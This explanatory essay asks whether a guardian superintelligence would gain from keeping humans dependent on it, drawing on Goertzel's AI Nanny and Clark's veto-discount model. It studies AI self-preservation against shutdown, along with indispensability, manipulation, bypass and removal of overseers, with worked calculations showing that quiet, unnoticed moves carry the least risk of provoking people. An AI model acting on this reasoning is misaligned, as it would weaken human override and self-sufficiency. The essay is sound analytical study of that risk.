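# Would a Protective Superintelligence Have an Incentive to Keep Humans Dependent on It?

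## What are a guardian superintelligence and human dependence on it?

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system meant to protect humanity from catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or a hostile AI. A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best human minds at practically every intellectual task, including science, planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one. People who propose a guardian doubt that governments can spot and stop every such danger in time.

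If a guardian protected people well for decades, they might stop doing the parts of that work they once did themselves and come to depend on the guardian. Their dependence might benefit the guardian, because people who can manage without it can more safely switch it off, and it can't protect anyone while it is off. This worry is older than the proposals for such a guardian. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a preprint on how an AI with benign goals might treat human control over it, traces the worry back to fiction. E. M. Forster's Machine keeps its people alive and supplied until they cannot do without it. Jack Williamson's Humanoids, whose makers told them to serve people and guard them from harm, make people dependent in much the same way by taking the order literally.

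### The AI Nanny and the Guardian AI

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher and company founder Ben Goertzel turned the idea of a guardian AI into a rough specification. He wanted a "mildly superhuman" system, by which he meant about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems across the world, online and in physical space. It would control a huge number of robots and connect to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation of homes and buildings.

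The Nanny's preprogrammed goals would be to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods, and to prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to achieve its other goals. Strong inhibitions would keep it from changing those goals, quickly raising its own intelligence, or doing things that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew beforehand. It would also have to stay open to thoughtful people's suggestions that it was misreading its instructions.

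The arrangement would last 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves once the children have grown up. But his specification has the Nanny hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. Goertzel thought humanity could launch the Nanny again if it had not solved its problems by then. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that permanently holds off the "Singularity", the runaway growth of machine intelligence.

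Even the temporary version would run for about eight generations, outlasting everyone who remembered how to live without it. Nothing on Goertzel's list of goals requires the Nanny to keep people skilled or equipped in the meantime, though he calls the list a simplified sketch. The mandate against threatening technologies could also, on a broad reading, cover the tools people would need to replace the Nanny. The rule about majority opposition would work against this dependence, but how much it would help depends on whether people could still tell what they ought to oppose. Goertzel is frank about the risk. His whole reply to the complaint that someone might see a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake, is "Oops." According to *Nanny AI*, a GreaterWrong wiki entry on the proposal, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving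 most of the problems of making any superintelligence safe, so the Nanny would not provide the extra time it is meant to provide.

A later argument, for a "Guardian AI", starts from a hypothesis in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". To illustrate the danger, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states have limited ability to stop crimes before they happen, the world has limited ability to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even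 if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The Guardian AI argument starts from the assumption that the hypothesis is true. Its proponents argue that a single failure could end everything, so each danger must be foreseen and removed in advance, without trial and error. This requires predicting technologies before they arrive, building defences against them, monitoring the whole world constantly, and being able to intervene anywhere. Proponents believe humans and their organisations can't do this, so a superintelligence must. It would have worldwide authority and considerable autonomy, under an international institution that stood above national law. To stay ahead, it would also cap the intelligence of every other AI and of enhanced humans, at a level proponents expect to be so high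 that nobody would suffer from the cap. The guardian would continue indefinitely, with no 200-year term.

This requires more than Bostrom's hypothesis provides. He counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. Humanity could survive such an event and learn from it, so the premise that there are no second chances needs a separate argument. Both proposals, though, share the features relevant to dependence. They give one system a job that people cannot do as well and the means to do it everywhere, for longer than anyone now alive could monitor it.

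### The parts of dependence

People depend on a guardian when they would fare much worse if it stopped, because they lack the skills, institutions or equipment to replace what it does. Someone who uses a calculator but can still do long division does not depend on it in this sense, since they lose little more than time when the battery dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint on ways AI could lead to catastrophe, makes the same point about delegation in general. It argues that the test is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, which they may become unable to do if they lose "knowledge, resources, or organizational capacity". A nominal right to take the work back does little to replace what they have lost.

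When writers discuss dependence, most have skills in mind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the danger "enfeeblement": people gradually lose the know-how to run their own civilization and become like passengers on a cruise ship that machines operate. Skills fade through disuse and may be slow to return. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which, once human capability has fallen close to zero, recovery takes sustained practice over a period far longer than institutions plan for. Nobody has observed this in a whole society.

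Institutions can decay even if individuals keep their skills. The refereed conference paper *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) draws on an older tradition in computing that regards an organisation as a network of requests, promises and assessments. If AI systems handle scheduling and coordination, people may fall out of practice at asking, promising, repairing breakdowns and holding each other to account. A country could then have plenty of epidemiologists but no health agency able to run a quarantine, because officials had not ordered one in forty years and people were not used to obeying such orders.

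Equipment is perhaps the easiest part to overlook. If only the guardian's software can operate a factory, people can't run it once the guardian stops, even if they understand how it works. Losses of equipment and skill also tend to go together. FCW (2016), a magazine on government technology, reported that putting analog controls back into the American electricity grid could be expensive and might require utilities to hire people to operate them, and that grid automation had already made those skills less common.

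### Managing without the guardian and correcting it

Self-sufficiency is people's ability to survive and recover if the guardian fails or someone switches it off. Ukraine faced a small test of something like this on 23 December 2015, when hackers attacked three regional electricity distributors. All three went down within half an hour of each other, cutting off power to about 225,000 people (ASIS International, 2017). The attackers also targeted the means of recovery. They disabled the backup power of two control centres and the remote control of many substations, so operators could not close the circuit breakers from a distance, and ran a program that erased and corrupted the companies' systems (Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security, 2016).

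The substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (Behr and Sobczak, 2016) reported that crews drove out and restored power by hand within six hours. This required switches that could be moved by hand, workers who knew how to move them, and companies able to send the right people to the right places, all of which dependence takes away. The emergency was also small. Three distributors lost their automation for a while, and the rest of the world went on as usual and could send help. If a guardian failed, there might be nowhere unaffected to send help.

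Override capacity is people's ability to judge the guardian's conduct and to correct, stop or replace it. Suppose the guardian closes a biology laboratory because it says the staff were a few weeks from making a dangerous virus. To review that decision and reverse it if necessary, people would need access to the evidence, scientists who could assess it without the guardian's help, and a body with the authority and practical means to reopen the laboratory or change the guardian's instructions. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the sequence as detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding and intervening, and they warn that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it.

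People can have one of these abilities without the other. A farming valley might feed and warm itself for years without the guardian but have no idea whether the guardian was treating the rest of the world well. A regulator might understand the guardian's every decision and hold the off switch, but in a country whose hospitals and water supply would fail within days of using it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this second situation when they note that an organisation can keep legal authority and physical access and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reports a related result from a formal model in which people limit how far AI systems can copy themselves. Even when people classify the systems' behaviour perfectly, compliant systems outgrow self-directed ones only if human independence from AI exceeds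 a threshold. The model concerns populations of reproducing systems, so it is only an analogy for a single guardian.

### Goals, incentives and alignment

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. A guardian's final goal would be to protect humanity, and its instrumental goals might include securing electricity, keeping its sensors accurate and continuing to operate. Stephen Omohundro, an early writer on the subject, argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers counteracted the tendency. Goertzel replied that this reasoning is mainly evolutionary and applies to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, which the Nanny would not have. This reply seems too hasty, because Omohundro attributes the tendency to "the intrinsic nature of goal driven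 systems" in the passage that Clark quotes, and humans might still turn off a guardian that has no rivals.

Here, an incentive is a gain an agent would get from some outcome. The agent may still not act, because the drawbacks of acting may outweigh the gain. Clark uses "incentive" more narrowly, only when the gain outweighs the drawbacks of at least one available action, and uses "regret" when no action meets that condition.

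*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a formal version of this idea. It draws an agent's situation as a diagram of causes and effects, and says the agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if controlling that variable is a tool for achieving utility. In its example, a system recommends content that shapes the user's opinions, and those opinions shape what the user clicks on. A system that aims for clicks may therefore try to influence opinions. The incentive disappears if no arrow in the diagram leads from the opinions to whatever the system aims for.

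The same diagram is easy to draw for a guardian. Its decisions (say, whether to train human engineers) affect how self-sufficient people are, which affects how likely they are to switch it off, which affects how well it can protect them. Because these links form a complete path, the guardian could have an incentive to influence people's self-sufficiency. The path doesn't show how strong that incentive is, or even whether it favors dependence or self-sufficiency, because the engineers' skill also directly affects people's safety if the guardian breaks down. Clark adds that this kind of test can show that a diagram permits an incentive, but not that a particular system has the incentive or exploits it.

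Alignment is the project of building AI systems that pursue what people intend or value. An aligned guardian would be trying to protect humanity, rather than pursuing something that only looked like protection during its training. Alignment alone doesn't settle whether the guardian would keep people dependent on it, since people can be safe and helpless at once. Whether it would object to their helplessness depends on what "protect" includes.

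A system is corrigible if it accepts and supports correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Researchers have tried to define this property formally. Being corrigible is different from having good goals. Goertzel's Nanny would have benevolent goals and a strong inhibition against changing them, and it would have to listen to people who thought it was misreading those goals. Goertzel concedes that it might misread the instruction to listen.

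### By-product, gain and action

Dependence could develop without any motive behind it. If a guardian handles every epidemic, doctors forget how to handle one. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes how AI systems in general shape what people learn and practise, so each version partly determines what people can do when the next one arrives. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, whose work Clark discusses, describe how competition among many systems could lead to a similar outcome without any agent intending it.

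Whether the guardian would gain from people's dependence is a separate question from how the dependence arose. A village doctor gains patients when the clinic in the next town closes, though she had nothing to do with the closure and may regret it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines incentives for influence broadly enough to include accidental side effects, as a conservative choice. That definition is too broad for a guardian, because any forgotten skill would count as evidence of an incentive.

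A gain from dependence also doesn't show that the guardian would act to bring dependence about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally separates incentives from intentions. An incentive concerns whether an agent doing as well as possible would benefit from controlling something, while an intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its course of action. Clark, who argues that the guardian would gain, also says that a direction without a magnitude yields "an incentive, not a prediction".

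Whether a protective superintelligence would have an incentive to keep people dependent is therefore mainly a question of whether it would gain by doing so. For it to act on that incentive, several more things would have to be true. It would have to recognise that human self-sufficiency affects its own survival, and take this into account when planning. It would need a way to foster dependence that its goals and constraints allowed. The expected gain would have to outweigh the drawbacks, including the chance that people would notice and shut it down for that reason. Fostering dependence would also have to serve its goals better than the alternatives, such as accepting that people might intervene.

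A guardian might keep humans dependent without sabotaging anything, for example by letting the last training course for grid engineers lapse. The lapse would be more than an ordinary by-product if the guardian would have kept the course going had the engineers' skills made no difference to its chances of being switched off.

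## How could human dependence help a guardian do its job?

The argument that a guardian would gain from human dependence has five premises:

1. The guardian can protect humanity only while it keeps running and keeps its mission.
2. People who are able to stop or redirect the guardian might do so.
3. The guardian counts such an intervention as a loss to its mission.
4. Dependence makes stopping the guardian so costly that people become less likely to do it.
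5. Nothing else in the guardian's goal outweighs this gain.

If all five are true, the guardian can expect to protect people better when they can't manage without it. It needn't dislike people or want power for its own sake.

The first premise fits most versions of the job. Goertzel gave his AI Nanny the goal of "keeping things on the planet under control" while people worked out how to create a good Singularity. It couldn't do that while switched off. More generally, an agent that has shut down can't achieve most goals, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains. Carlsmith (2021) goes further in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He argues that agents that plan well and understand their situation will by default have instrumental reasons to gain and keep power.

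Clark makes an exception for tasks that an agent can delegate, or can finish by starting a process that carries on without it. For example, a guardian that protected people by building shelters and stocking them with vaccines could do much of its work in advance, and people could then switch it off without much harm to its mission. This would not work for a guardian that had to watch every laboratory on Earth for new viruses.

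A fairly small group of operators, company staff and regulators could stop the guardian, even while it was keeping people alive. Clark points out that liability, competition, political pressure or caution might lead them to do so, and these reasons may have little to do with how well the guardian is protecting everyone else. For example, a government might suspend the guardian two weeks before an election because the guardian had closed a popular factory.

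One objection is that people couldn't stop a superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, argues that a superintelligence would anticipate attempts to shut it down and prepare countermeasures. A guardian that had already made itself unstoppable would not need dependence for protection. Dependence would therefore protect only a guardian that was strong enough to run civilization's defences but could still be switched off, perhaps because its designers forbade it to tamper with the switch. Dependence could give such a guardian a countermeasure that didn't involve touching the switch.

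The weakest premise is that the guardian counts intervention as a loss. People sometimes stop a machine because it is making a mistake, and a guardian that cared about its mission should want them to. Suppose it mistakes a harmless strain of flu for an engineered plague and starts sealing off cities. An official who switches it off has helped it protect humanity. The premise is true only of something close to what Clark calls a settled agent, which sees no value in human intervention for correcting either its goal or its own mistakes. Clark sees much the same weakness in his own argument. He assumes that people's reasons for intervening come from outside and are hard to predict, but concedes that some of those reasons carry information about what the goal should be.

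The last premise is also open to doubt, since a guardian might value human freedom or worry about what would happen to helpless people if it broke down.

### A switch nobody can afford to use

Officials deciding whether to stop the guardian have to compare the expected harm of leaving it on with that of shutting it down. Suppose they think there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a fault that will kill ten million people. Leaving it on would then cause 500,000 expected deaths. If hospitals, water and power can keep going without the guardian, so that a month's shutdown would kill 20,000 people, the officials should stop it and investigate. If those services depend on it so heavily that a month's shutdown would kill two million, they should leave it on.

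The officials have the same evidence, legal authority and switch in both countries, but in the dependent country they must be surer of the fault before using the switch. Stopping the guardian saves lives on average once the chance of the fault exceeds 0.2 per cent in the self-sufficient country and 20 per cent in the dependent one. By that measure, dependence has made the guardian a hundred times harder to stop.

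Human self-sufficiency matters to the guardian even when people have no thought of rebelling. Stored food and a crew that can run the power station by hand look like ordinary precautions against a breakdown, but they also make it easier for people to act on doubts about the guardian. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that handing authority to AI need not disempower people permanently, because they may keep ways to replace it and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

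Other writers have described the dependent country's predicament. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article on the duty to regulate AI, warns that once an AI is part of power grids, communications and the financial system, people may be unable to shut it down without disrupting civilization. Carlsmith considers cases in which people could correct a system that had gained power but would not accept the damage this would cause. In one example, the system has made so many copies of itself that removing them all would mean shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. He also notes that a system could gain power largely by peaceful means, for example by supplying valuable goods and services. Carlsmith is writing about misaligned systems, but people would face the same choice with a benevolent one.

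A plan for managing without the guardian makes a shutdown less damaging only if people can carry it out. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for companies that rely on AI, counts a human fallback only if the company has staffed it, the staff can still work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. It calls the fallback "fictional" if the company has dismantled the manual process or let it deteriorate. A country might likewise have written emergency procedures that nobody has ever followed.

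Switching the guardian off would not bring the old skills back either. *AI Debris* (2026), which examines what failed AI systems leave behind in organisations, notes that an organisation may be left short of skilled staff, knowledge that nobody wrote down, and confidence in human decisions, although people often expect human abilities to return naturally once a system has gone. The officials in the example above therefore could not assume that the deaths would stop after the first month.

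Dependence doesn't always protect a guardian in this way. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes "governable dependence", in which people can see what they have handed over and keep the abilities they need to supervise the system, contest its decisions and recover from its failures. People could leave all their asteroid-tracking to a guardian and still easily do without it for a month, because few asteroids arrive in that time, but doing without it would be much harder if it ran their water supply.

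Dependence also protects the guardian better against shutdown than against redirection. If engineers can change its instructions while it is running, they can redirect it without interrupting the services people depend on, such as a hospital's power. People who need a guardian might still be able to replace this one if they have another system ready, so dependence would protect it from replacement only if people depended on it in particular.

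Dependence can harm people even when the system gains nothing from it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses an AI whose top objective is to shut itself down, and which does useful work only because it can't find a way to shut down. Such an AI would gain nothing from people's dependence, because staying on is not its goal. But if people came to depend on it for their survival and it then found a way to shut down, they would be hurt as much as if they had lost a guardian that aimed to stay on.

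### How dependence could make the mission easier

Dependence could also make the work of protection easier, and this would be true even if nobody could ever switch the guardian off.

People who depend on the guardian for their science and industry would probably build fewer dangerous things. A population that had given up advanced biology and no longer designed its own computers would leave the guardian much less to prevent. People might also become easier to predict. If the guardian supplied everyone's food, medicine and transport, it would know their routines, and someone assembling a secret laboratory would stand out.

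Third, a guardian would not have to train people to take over if they stayed dependent on it. Keeping them able to take over requires teachers, spare equipment and, above all, practice, which may require turning the guardian off. In the mathematical model behind *The enrichment paradox*, people keep their skills partly by doing the work themselves when AI is unavailable. In simulations with a highly capable AI that was always available, human capability settled at 0.127, below the model's collapse threshold of 0.3. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, capability settled at 0.346. The benefit ranged from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 11 depending on the model's settings, and nobody has measured it in a real society.

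For a guardian, though, a quarter of the time without AI would mean three months a year with nobody watching for engineered viruses. Real drills could be shorter or take place in one region at a time, which would reduce protection much less. The guardian would still give up some protection now in return for human skills that it might never need.

The kinds of human incapacity that make a guardian's mission easier are not always the ones that protect it from shutdown. A farmer who can grow food without the guardian's machines makes a shutdown easier to survive but poses no danger to anyone. If she forgot how to farm, the guardian would save the resources needed to train her, but its mission would be no easier in any other way. A virologist could make a dangerous virus, but she is also one of the few people who could check the guardian's claim that a laboratory was about to release one. Losing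 her skills would therefore make the mission easier and also weaken override capacity.

The two gains also call for different remedies. If people promised never to switch the guardian off, and it believed them, it would no longer need dependence to protect itself, but it might still prefer that they not study virology. If it could make virology safe, for instance by checking every order for synthetic DNA, the virologists' skills would matter less to its mission but would still help people judge and replace it.

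Human dependence might not make the guardian's job easier overall, because the guardian would have to do everything that people had stopped doing, without a break.

### Clark's model

Clark's preprint expresses the protection from shutdown in formulas that readers can use. It has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. Clark revised it through 45 rounds of criticism by panels of AI language models and adopted some of their wording, by his own account. He says this process is no substitute for peer review. The algebra is short enough to check by hand, but the assumptions behind it have not had independent expert scrutiny.

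The model starts with what the guardian could expect to achieve if people never intervened. Call this 100. Let *v* be the chance that people intervene and *L* the loss to the guardian's goal if they do. The override discount, which Clark calls the veto discount, is then

*d* = *vL*

and the guardian can expect to achieve 100 − *d*.

Clark separates people's capacity to intervene from their propensity to do so. People have the capacity if the switch exists and somebody can throw it. Their propensity is how likely they are to throw it. Dependence on the guardian lowers that propensity by giving people more reason to leave the switch alone, even though it still works.

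Clark ran a small experiment that shows how much this distinction matters. He gave eight AI models the premises of his argument, including the premise that intervention has no corrective value, and asked what followed. In the first version, he described the override as outside the agent's control. Three of the eight models declined to conclude that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely, because they said it had no way to do so. When he rewrote the premises to separate capacity from propensity and repeated the test, 60 of 79 answers drew the conclusion. A single AI model scored all the answers and was not blind to the test's purpose, so the exact count deserves little weight. The test suggests that a capable system could work out the argument from its premises, but it gives no evidence that any system accepts those premises about itself.

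Clark then compares four ways the guardian could respond to the chance of intervention.

- Compliance means accepting it. The guardian carries on with its work and bears the discount *d*.
- Indispensability means becoming necessary for things that people value, so that they become less willing to intervene. The guardian has to spend effort on being useful, and people may build a substitute anyway.
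- Influence means changing people's reasons for intervening. It ranges from open negotiation to manipulation. It takes time, and people may notice.
- Removal means taking away people's power to intervene, at the extreme by getting rid of them. Clark assumes that a failed attempt would almost certainly provoke the intervention that the guardian was trying to avoid.

If removal succeeds, the guardian also loses whatever people supplied, such as electricity, hardware and repairs. If those were worth 30 points to its mission and the discount was 6, getting rid of humanity would leave it 24 points worse off, even if the attempt used no resources and was certain to work. This comparison hardly matters for a guardian, since killing the people it is meant to protect would defeat its purpose. Locking out a few hundred overseers would not obviously defeat that purpose, and Clark treats it as a separate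 and more worrying case.

He also describes an option called bypass, in which the agent arranges its own power, equipment and copies until nothing people control can stop it. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which an AI gradually moves key industries into space. Bypass makes the guardian less dependent on people. People are slower to see indispensability as a threat than bypass, because at first they see only good service.

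Clark illustrates indispensability with the bank that is "too big to fail". He observes that employees, companies and government contractors almost never try to remove the people they answer to, but often make themselves hard to replace. This is fair evidence that indispensability works as protection, but weaker evidence that a guardian would seek it. Bankers have salaries and careers to protect, while a guardian might care only about its mission.

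To compare the responses, Clark calculates the net gain of each one over compliance:

*R* = *qΔ* − *c* − *p*(*d′* − *d*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *R* is the net gain. Compliance scores zero, so a response is worth trying only if *R* is positive.
- *q* is the chance that the response works.
- *Δ* is the part of the override discount that the guardian gets back if it works. For indispensability and influence this is always less than *d*, because some chance of intervention remains.
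- *c* is the cost of the attempt, which the guardian pays whether or not it works.
- *p* is the chance that the attempt provokes an intervention that would not otherwise have happened.
- *d′* is the expected loss from a provoked intervention. Clark assumes that it is at least as large as *L*, since people who think the guardian is manoeuvring against them are unlikely to go easier on it.
- *d* is the ordinary override discount. The formula subtracts it from *d′* because a provoked intervention takes the place of the risk the guardian was already running.

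The chances *q* and *p* can't add up to more than 1. Whatever remains is the chance that the attempt fails and nobody reacts.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that people will intervene, so *v* = 0.1, and that an intervention would reduce what the guardian achieves by 60 points, so *L* = 60. The override discount is 0.1 × 60 = 6, and a compliant guardian can expect to achieve 94.

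Suppose the guardian considers making itself indispensable by taking over emergency control of every power grid. It loses half a point by trying (*c* = 0.5), and the attempt has a 70 per cent chance of working (*q* = 0.7). If it works, the guardian recovers four of the six points (*Δ* = 4). With *L* unchanged, this is equivalent to cutting the chance of intervention from one in ten to one in thirty. If people see the move as a power grab and react, the guardian loses 80 points (*d′* = 80).

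If the chance of provoking people is 5 per cent, the net gain is

*R* = 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 − 0.05 × (80 − 6) = 2.8 − 0.5 − 3.7 = −1.4

If it is 1 per cent, the net gain is

*R* = 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 − 0.01 × (80 − 6) = 2.8 − 0.5 − 0.74 = 1.56

The same results come from working through the possible outcomes one at a time.

| Outcome of the attempt | Mission achieved, before the cost of the attempt | Chance if *p* = 0.05 | Chance if *p* = 0.01 |
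|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 98 | 70% | 70% |
| It fails and nobody reacts | 94 | 25% | 29% |
| It provokes an intervention | 20 | 5% | 1% |
| Average, after the cost of 0.5 | | 92.6 | 95.56 |

Compliance gives 94, so the attempt loses 1.4 points in one case and gains 1.56 in the other.

The guardian has the same goal in both cases, and people have the same switch. Dependence also recovers 2.8 points on average in both, so the guardian has the same incentive, but acting on it is a net gain in only one case. The difference comes entirely from how likely people are to react, and with these numbers the break-even point is a *p* of about 3.1 per cent. Showing that a guardian would be safer among dependent people is therefore not enough to predict that it would make them dependent. The prediction also has to specify what the guardian would do and how likely people would be to object.

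A small change in *p* matters so much because a provoked intervention is a disaster for the guardian, while the gain from success is modest. At a 5 per cent chance of provocation, even removing the entire six-point discount would only let the guardian break even. This favours methods that people welcome or don't notice. For example, failing to replace the last instructor who knew how to use the manual controls might carry less than a 1 per cent risk of a reaction, while cutting the cables to those controls would carry far more.

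Clark's formula has no term for an easier mission, but one can be added. Suppose that successfully making people dependent also raised what the guardian could achieve by two points, because they stopped building things it had to guard against. That would add 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to the net gain and exactly cancel the loss in the 5 per cent case. If dependence instead lowered what the guardian could achieve by three points, because people would fare worse whenever the guardian broke down, the net gain would fall by 2.1. The 1 per cent case would then go from a gain of 1.56 to a loss of 0.54, and the premise that nothing else in the goal outweighs the gain would be false.

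These numbers are inventions, and nobody knows the real ones. Clark himself doesn't claim to know which response would win.

### More than one round

The model describes a single decision, whereas dependence builds up over years. Suppose the guardian in the example succeeds and its discount falls from 6 to 2, and it then considers a second step with the same chances, cost and penalty. It can now recover at most two points. Even at a 1 per cent chance of provocation, the second step would gain at most 1.4 − 0.5 − 0.78 = 0.12. Clark concludes from similar reasoning that attempts to reduce the chance of intervention tend to be self-limiting, because each success leaves less to recover while the costs stay the same.

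The next step might be less risky, however, because people who have lost the ability to judge the guardian's conduct are less likely to notice it. If the first success cut the chance of provocation to 0.1 per cent, the guardian could gain up to 0.82 from the second step. Clark acknowledges a more serious version of this problem. An agent might first weaken whatever makes removal not worth the risk, such as people's ability to detect an attempt, and only then attempt it. A comparison of single moves can't represent that plan.

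*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* describes a feedback loop in which people who suspect an AI of wanting control may shut it down first, which gives the AI a reason to avoid shutdown. It criticizes models of shutdown for often treating its probability as a fixed outside input. Growing dependence could set off the same loop. People who saw that a shutdown would do more harm every year would have a reason to act before the harm became too great, so the guardian's first steps toward dependence might raise the chance of intervention before later steps lowered it. If the simulations in *The enrichment paradox* are a guide, people could also make shutdowns less harmful by using the off switch, because each period without the guardian would give them practice for the next.

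Clark notes that the responses can also overlap. A guardian that complies with every instruction can become indispensable just by being good at its job. It might also dislike risk, in which case it would give more weight to the outcome worth only 20 points than a risk-neutral guardian would. Clark thinks this would probably make trying to avoid intervention less attractive, though he doesn't prove it.

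The guardian might also strike a bargain with people. Clark mentions that an agent could verifiably commit not to interfere with people's power to override it, and that both sides might gain. For example, a guardian might agree to a yearly drill in which each region runs without it for a week, in exchange for a promise that people would switch it off only after a public inquiry. People would keep their skills, and the guardian would face fewer shutdowns for reasons unrelated to safety.

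## When would this incentive be strong, and when would it fade?

Dependence protects a guardian from shutdown only if the guardian can affect how capable people are and people can affect whether it keeps running. A weak guardian has little influence over human skills. For example, a system that advises one health ministry can't decide whether a country trains grid engineers. An overwhelmingly strong guardian could prevent that training but would have little need to, because people could hardly shut it down anyway. The incentive should therefore be strongest in between, while control is still contested.

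This peak is an inference. Clark doesn't derive it, and no guardian exists in which anyone could look for it. But a simplified version of his formula offers a way to test it. The protection a guardian can expect to gain from dependence is

*q* × (*v*₁ − *v*₂) × *L*

Here *v*₁ is the chance that self-sufficient people would stop it, and *v*₂ is the chance that dependent people would. As before, *q* is the chance of success and *L* is the loss from an intervention. The table uses invented numbers, with *L* at 60 points out of 100, as in the earlier example. Its last row assumes that the guardian also saves one point if it doesn't have to keep people trained.

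| | Weak guardian | Contested guardian | Overwhelming guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that self-sufficient people stop it | 40% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Chance that dependent people stop it | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Chance that it can make people dependent | 1% | 70% | 100% |
| Expected protection from shutdown, in points | 0.18 | 2.8 | 0.06 |
| Expected saving on training, in points | 0.01 | 0.7 | 1 |

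The fall on the right of the table is fairly robust. A guardian can't lose more than its whole mission if it is interrupted, so *L* can't exceed 100. If people have only a 0.2 per cent chance of stopping it, dependence can't be worth more than 0.2 points as protection, whatever the other numbers are.

The rise on the left is less certain because it depends on the assumption that a system needs power to change what people can do. People often give up skills willingly. For example, a satnav has no authority over drivers, but drivers who always follow one may never learn the roads. A weak but very convenient guardian could have a *q* much higher than 1 per cent, and the incentive would then begin earlier.

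The contested guardian has the most to gain from making people dependent, but it has to worry about people noticing, while the overwhelming guardian has almost nothing to gain or fear. Clark points out that the threat of a harsh response does not deter an agent that is sure it will succeed. If making people dependent carried no risk, the overwhelming guardian would still gain 0.05 points overall even after losing 0.01 points in the process, and an agent that took every available gain would take this one.

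The strength of the incentive depends on the balance of power over the off switch, which can differ from the general balance of power. If designers prevented a guardian from tampering with its switch, control of the switch would stay contested however capable the guardian became, and its incentive to keep humans dependent could stay near its peak for as long as the guardian ran. The restriction would still be worth having, but designers would also need to rule out fostering dependence.

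### How the incentive limits itself

Clark's point that each successful attempt leaves less to recover applies to a single guardian over time, not to guardians of different strengths. He adds that an attempt stops being worth making once the override discount is smaller than *c*/*q*, the cost of the attempt divided by its chance of success.

In the earlier example, the threshold is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71 points. With *L* at 60, the guardian would stop once the chance of intervention fell to about 1.2 per cent. If the attempt also had a 1 per cent chance of provoking people, with the same 80-point penalty as before, the guardian would stop sooner, at about 3 per cent, even if the next step could remove all the remaining risk.

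The result is reassuring if the guardian behaves well. If people have little reason to interfere with it, the discount is already close to zero, and trying to reduce it would not be worth the resources. Clark writes that the incentive then "exists in sign and vanishes in force". He also notes that hardware failure and rival agents could end a guardian's work too, and that human intervention may not be the most important of these threats.

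One reason not to rely on this too heavily is that *L* may change as *v* falls. Suppose the people who would pause the guardian for a weekend over a minor grievance lose interest first, leaving those who want to dismantle it. Interventions are then rarer but worse, so the discount falls more slowly than the chance of intervention does. Clark allows for this and leaves open where a long series of attempts would end.

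The other reason is that the threshold exists only if the attempt costs something. Clark assumes that this cost, *c*, is never negative. That is reasonable for lobbying or taking over a power grid, but a guardian that lets a training course lapse saves the teachers' salaries. When the attempt saves at least as much as it costs, there is no point at which the guardian stops having a reason to make it.

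### Untrained through indifference

The saving on training doesn't depend on whether people might stop the guardian, so it needn't fade when they no longer can. It grows from left to right in the table because a stronger guardian is better able to achieve it.

Some drawbacks of keeping people capable may even grow as the guardian gets stronger. If it normally prevents ten deaths a week, a practice week without it means ten more deaths, and if it prevents ten thousand, the practice week means ten thousand more. Other drawbacks would shrink, since a very capable guardian could teach engineering with little effort and would have less to fear from virologists. But if its goal gives no weight to human skill, any remaining effort or risk is a reason not to teach. An unstoppable guardian might therefore leave people unable to run a water supply even if it had no reason to weaken them.

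The guardian's motive would still make a practical difference. If a town decided to train its own grid engineers at its own expense, a guardian that wanted protection from shutdown would have a reason to discourage it, while a merely indifferent one would leave the town alone unless the training got in its way. People could remedy indifference by paying for the training themselves or by making human competence part of the guardian's task. Those remedies would be harder to apply if the guardian gained from their failure.

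### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

Economists have studied similar incentives in people. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) describe how managers can keep their jobs by investing the company's money in things that are worth more under their management than under anyone else's. A humbler example of theirs is a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can follow.

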